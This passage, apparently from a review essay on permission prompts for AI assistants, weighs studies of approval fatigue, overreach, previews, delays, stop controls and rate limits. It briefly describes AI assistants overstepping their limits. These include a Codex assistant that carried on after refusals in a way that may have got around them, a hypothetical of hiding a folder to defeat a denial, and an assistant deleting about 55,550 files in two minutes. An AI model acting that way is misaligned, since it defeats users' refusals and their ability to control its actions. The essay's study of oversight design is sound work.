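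Recruitment was only partly random, because 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group joined through later recruitment for that group alone. Leaving them out makes the gaps slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. That is reassuring, but only 16 of the remaining 94 people are then in the standing-rules group, compared with about 31 under equal random assignment. If many people gave up at the extra step of setting rules, those who finished may have been unusually willing to go along with the assistant.

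### When the user approves an overreach

Yan counts an action as an overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, even when the participant approves it. But a user who understands a prompt and presses "Allow" has given express consent, which authorizes the assistant to act. Most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm their flight. Many people would be pleased with an assistant that offered to do this, and it seems wrong to call the participants' approval a failure of the permission system.

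If approvals depended only on what people wanted, the permission design should have made little difference. The table shows the share of prompts participants approved for each overreach.

| Proposed overreach | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
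| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

The last column is not quite comparable with the others because people who had set "never" for private information saw no prompt about it, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. If they are all counted as refusals, 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%) still let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 35% under per-action approval.

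The design probably influenced what people approved, but Yan's experiment does not show which group decided better. People who had to answer 18 prompts may have become suspicious and refused things they would have liked, while those who had set rules may have assumed that any request still reaching them had passed some check. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

Before the task, Yan asked participants whether the assistant should do various things on its own, with "never" as one option. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach prompts were for actions the participant had said the assistant should never take on its own, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or pressed "Allow" without much thought. At the end, Yan showed participants the actions that had gone ahead and let them mark any as "Not what I wanted". Those answers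 would be the most direct evidence of whether people stood by their approvals, but the paper does not report them.

An approval is a legitimate change of mind if the user understood the action when approving it. Someone who has said "never delete personal letters" can still approve a prompt that names the former partner whose letters would be deleted and shows that the deletion is permanent. A prompt that reads "Delete 412 messages?" gives the user no reason to think the deletion would go against that earlier instruction.

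### Approvals in everyday work

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts as a sign of approval fatigue. By comparison, Yan's per-action group approved about 73% of the 18 scripted actions, although a large share of those actions were overreaches.

The 93% approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people catch mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 prompts are for actions the user would not want, and the user refuses 70 prompts, those refusals could include all 50 unwanted actions or none of them.

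Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code, in which a model decides which actions to approve, partly to reduce approval fatigue. The model can still be wrong. Yan cites a stress test in which it failed to escalate some actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Users are less likely to notice these mistakes because they never see a prompt for the actions the model approves.

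Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast assistant "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents may have described themselves as more careful than they are, and people who volunteer for a study of permissions may care more about the subject than most.

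About 77% of the respondents said they looked more closely at prompts to write or delete files or to gain wider powers over the computer, and 64% said the same of unexpected prompts. This suggests that designers could drop many routine prompts without losing much scrutiny, as long as they keep the prompts about deletion.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people approve prompts out of tiredness or haste. A predictor like Wu and colleagues', trained on such answers, could learn to approve whatever tired users approve.

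Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found a permitted alternative or a way around the refusal. If a user refuses to let an assistant delete a folder, moving the folder to a hidden location may comply with the refusal but defeat its purpose. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between "don't do this" and "don't pursue this approach at all". A user who has only a "Deny" button can refuse a request but may still be unable to stop what they object to.

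### When users want a final check

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that people may want a final check even on something they have requested. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw. One was to draft and send an email to a professor, using a test account. All 20 objected that the assistant had sent the email without asking them to confirm. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email but still wanted to review the text first.

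Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which is regret at letting the assistant act even though it did the job competently. The term fits the student who praised the email but thought sending it unchecked was risky. It fits the whole group less well, because some students may simply have disliked the email. They rated the email task the least successful of the five, at 3.70 out of 5. The researchers also asked what was most confusing or risky about each task, which invites complaints.

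The students wanted the assistant to ask first for some tasks more than others. On a five-point scale, this preference averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The lowest score was for checking which version of an assignment to submit. A mistake there could be serious, but the assistant only gave advice, which the student could check before submitting anything. The email went to another person, and nobody could recall it. Because the two tasks differed in several ways, the study does not show which difference mattered most.

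In Yan's results, people ask for control and then approve nearly everything, but the students' complaint suggests that this control is still useful to them. Someone who reviews twenty emails and sends them all unchanged has still had twenty chances to correct one. The students had agreed to an email before seeing the one that went out.

### Turning one answer into a rule

An assistant could prompt users less often by treating each answer as a rule for similar cases. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing such designs. The researchers used it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could make deciding easier, but no design was best in every case.

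One of these assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary of the results, a rule that suited the first case did not always suit a later one. Suppose a user lets the assistant delete an expired offer from a bookshop. That approval is consistent with several rules: "delete expired offers", "delete promotional mail" and "delete everything from this bookshop". The last rule would also delete receipts and an unused gift voucher.

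Some decisions depend on facts that only the user has. Brigham and colleagues describe an assistant that receives a request to forward the details of a family reunion from someone who may or may not be a relative. A rule such as "share family plans with family" doesn't help if the assistant can't tell who belongs to the family.

Yan proposes a more cautious design, in which the software waits for a pattern and then suggests a narrow rule for the user to confirm. After the user approves several messages to the same colleague, for example, it might offer to stop asking about that colleague but keep asking about new recipients. Confirming the rule would be express consent, unlike repeated clicking. It would help if the assistant also listed some past messages that the rule would have covered, so that the user could spot any they would still want to be asked about before agreeing. By contrast,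 two of the proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed update permissions based on users' choices without letting users prevent or reverse the change.

### Does convenience have to reduce control?

The best argument for assistants that rarely ask is that people who are asked too often skim, approve requests by default or turn the prompts off. A system that asks about everything may therefore give users less control in practice than one that asks rarely. Delegating is also the user's decision, and an assistant that keeps asking overrides it.

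The best argument for control is that users cannot prevent an action they never hear about. Saving a few seconds on each of a thousand harmless actions may not make up for the loss of one irreplaceable letter. Users can also easily notice convenience every day, but they may notice the loss of control only after something has gone wrong. Yan found that people felt equally in control under all three designs, which suggests that users will not reliably demand better protection.

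Both arguments are sound, but neither shows that reducing interruptions must always reduce control. In Yan's experiment, automated review produced 8 fewer prompts per person than per-action approval and blocked only 5.7 points less overreach, a small gap for a study of this size. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) goes further and argues that sending too many decisions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make a system less safe.

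Asking users to approve fewer actions can protect them better. In an invented example, an assistant proposes 100 actions a day, 5 of them unwanted. A user who has to approve all 100 gets tired and catches only 40% of the unwanted ones, or 2. If an automated reviewer instead sends the user only 20 actions, including 4 of the 5 unwanted ones, and allows the rest, the user has fewer prompts to read and catches 80% of those 4, or 3.2 on average. This depends on how well the reviewer selects actions. If it sent only 2 of the unwanted ones, a user who caught both would do no better than before.

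### Batches, previews and delays

Batching means asking one question about many actions. It works well for newsletters grouped by sender, but it gives the user less control if the question shows only a total and the user can't see that it includes a former partner's letters. Batching can also mean that the assistant asks too late. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps of a task rather than everything at the end, since an early mistake can spoil all the later work.

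A preview shows the exact action before it happens, such as the full text and recipient of an email. Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews. Reading a preview takes some time, but much less than writing the email. Previews are harder to provide for long tasks, because later actions may depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, an assistant can't preview its reply to an answer that hasn't arrived.

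Delayed execution lets the user cancel an action before it takes effect. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which they proceed automatically. A delay may be even more useful for email, where a user who has asked the assistant to send a message could have ten minutes to read it and stop it. But designers may treat silence during the countdown as consent to an action the user never requested, as Friday did with its five-minute limit for meetings. A countdown is therefore fair only for actions the user has already authorised.

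When software delays or batches actions, the situation may change between the approval and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies cases in which evidence of permission was valid earlier but no longer authorises the action when it takes effect. For example, a user might approve deleting every message from an airline, and a boarding pass might arrive before the deletion runs. The software should delete only the messages on the list the user saw, and check just before acting that the user has not withdrawn permission.

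### A stop control that works

A reliable stop control barely reduces convenience, because the user needs it only when something goes wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop their assistants when necessary. They were often sitting at the computer where the assistant was working, but someone with an always-on assistant may have only a phone at hand.

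A stop control has to work outside the model to be reliable. When the user presses it, the software should immediately refuse all further tool calls, without waiting for the model to read a message. The control should work from any device on which the user can start a task, and should cover scheduled jobs and any other models the assistant has started. Spark's browser stop button does not end the task, so users who press it may think they have stopped more than they have. After stopping, the software should list what the assistant had finished, what was under way and what it had not started, because the user may need to repair a half-finished job.

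An assistant can do damage in seconds, so a speed limit on risky actions would give the user time to stop it. If an assistant could move at most 20 messages a minute to the trash, moving 412 would take about 21 minutes, which hardly matters for a job that can run in the background. A user who noticed a mistake and stopped the assistant after three minutes would have at most 60 messages to recover. Under the same limit, the assistant that deleted about 55,550 files in less than two minutes would have deleted no more than 40 in that time.

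When an assistant works overnight, the user needs a limit set in advance, such as an account permission that lets the assistant archive mail but not delete it. A limit on how fast the assistant acts doesn't help a user who is asleep and can't step in.
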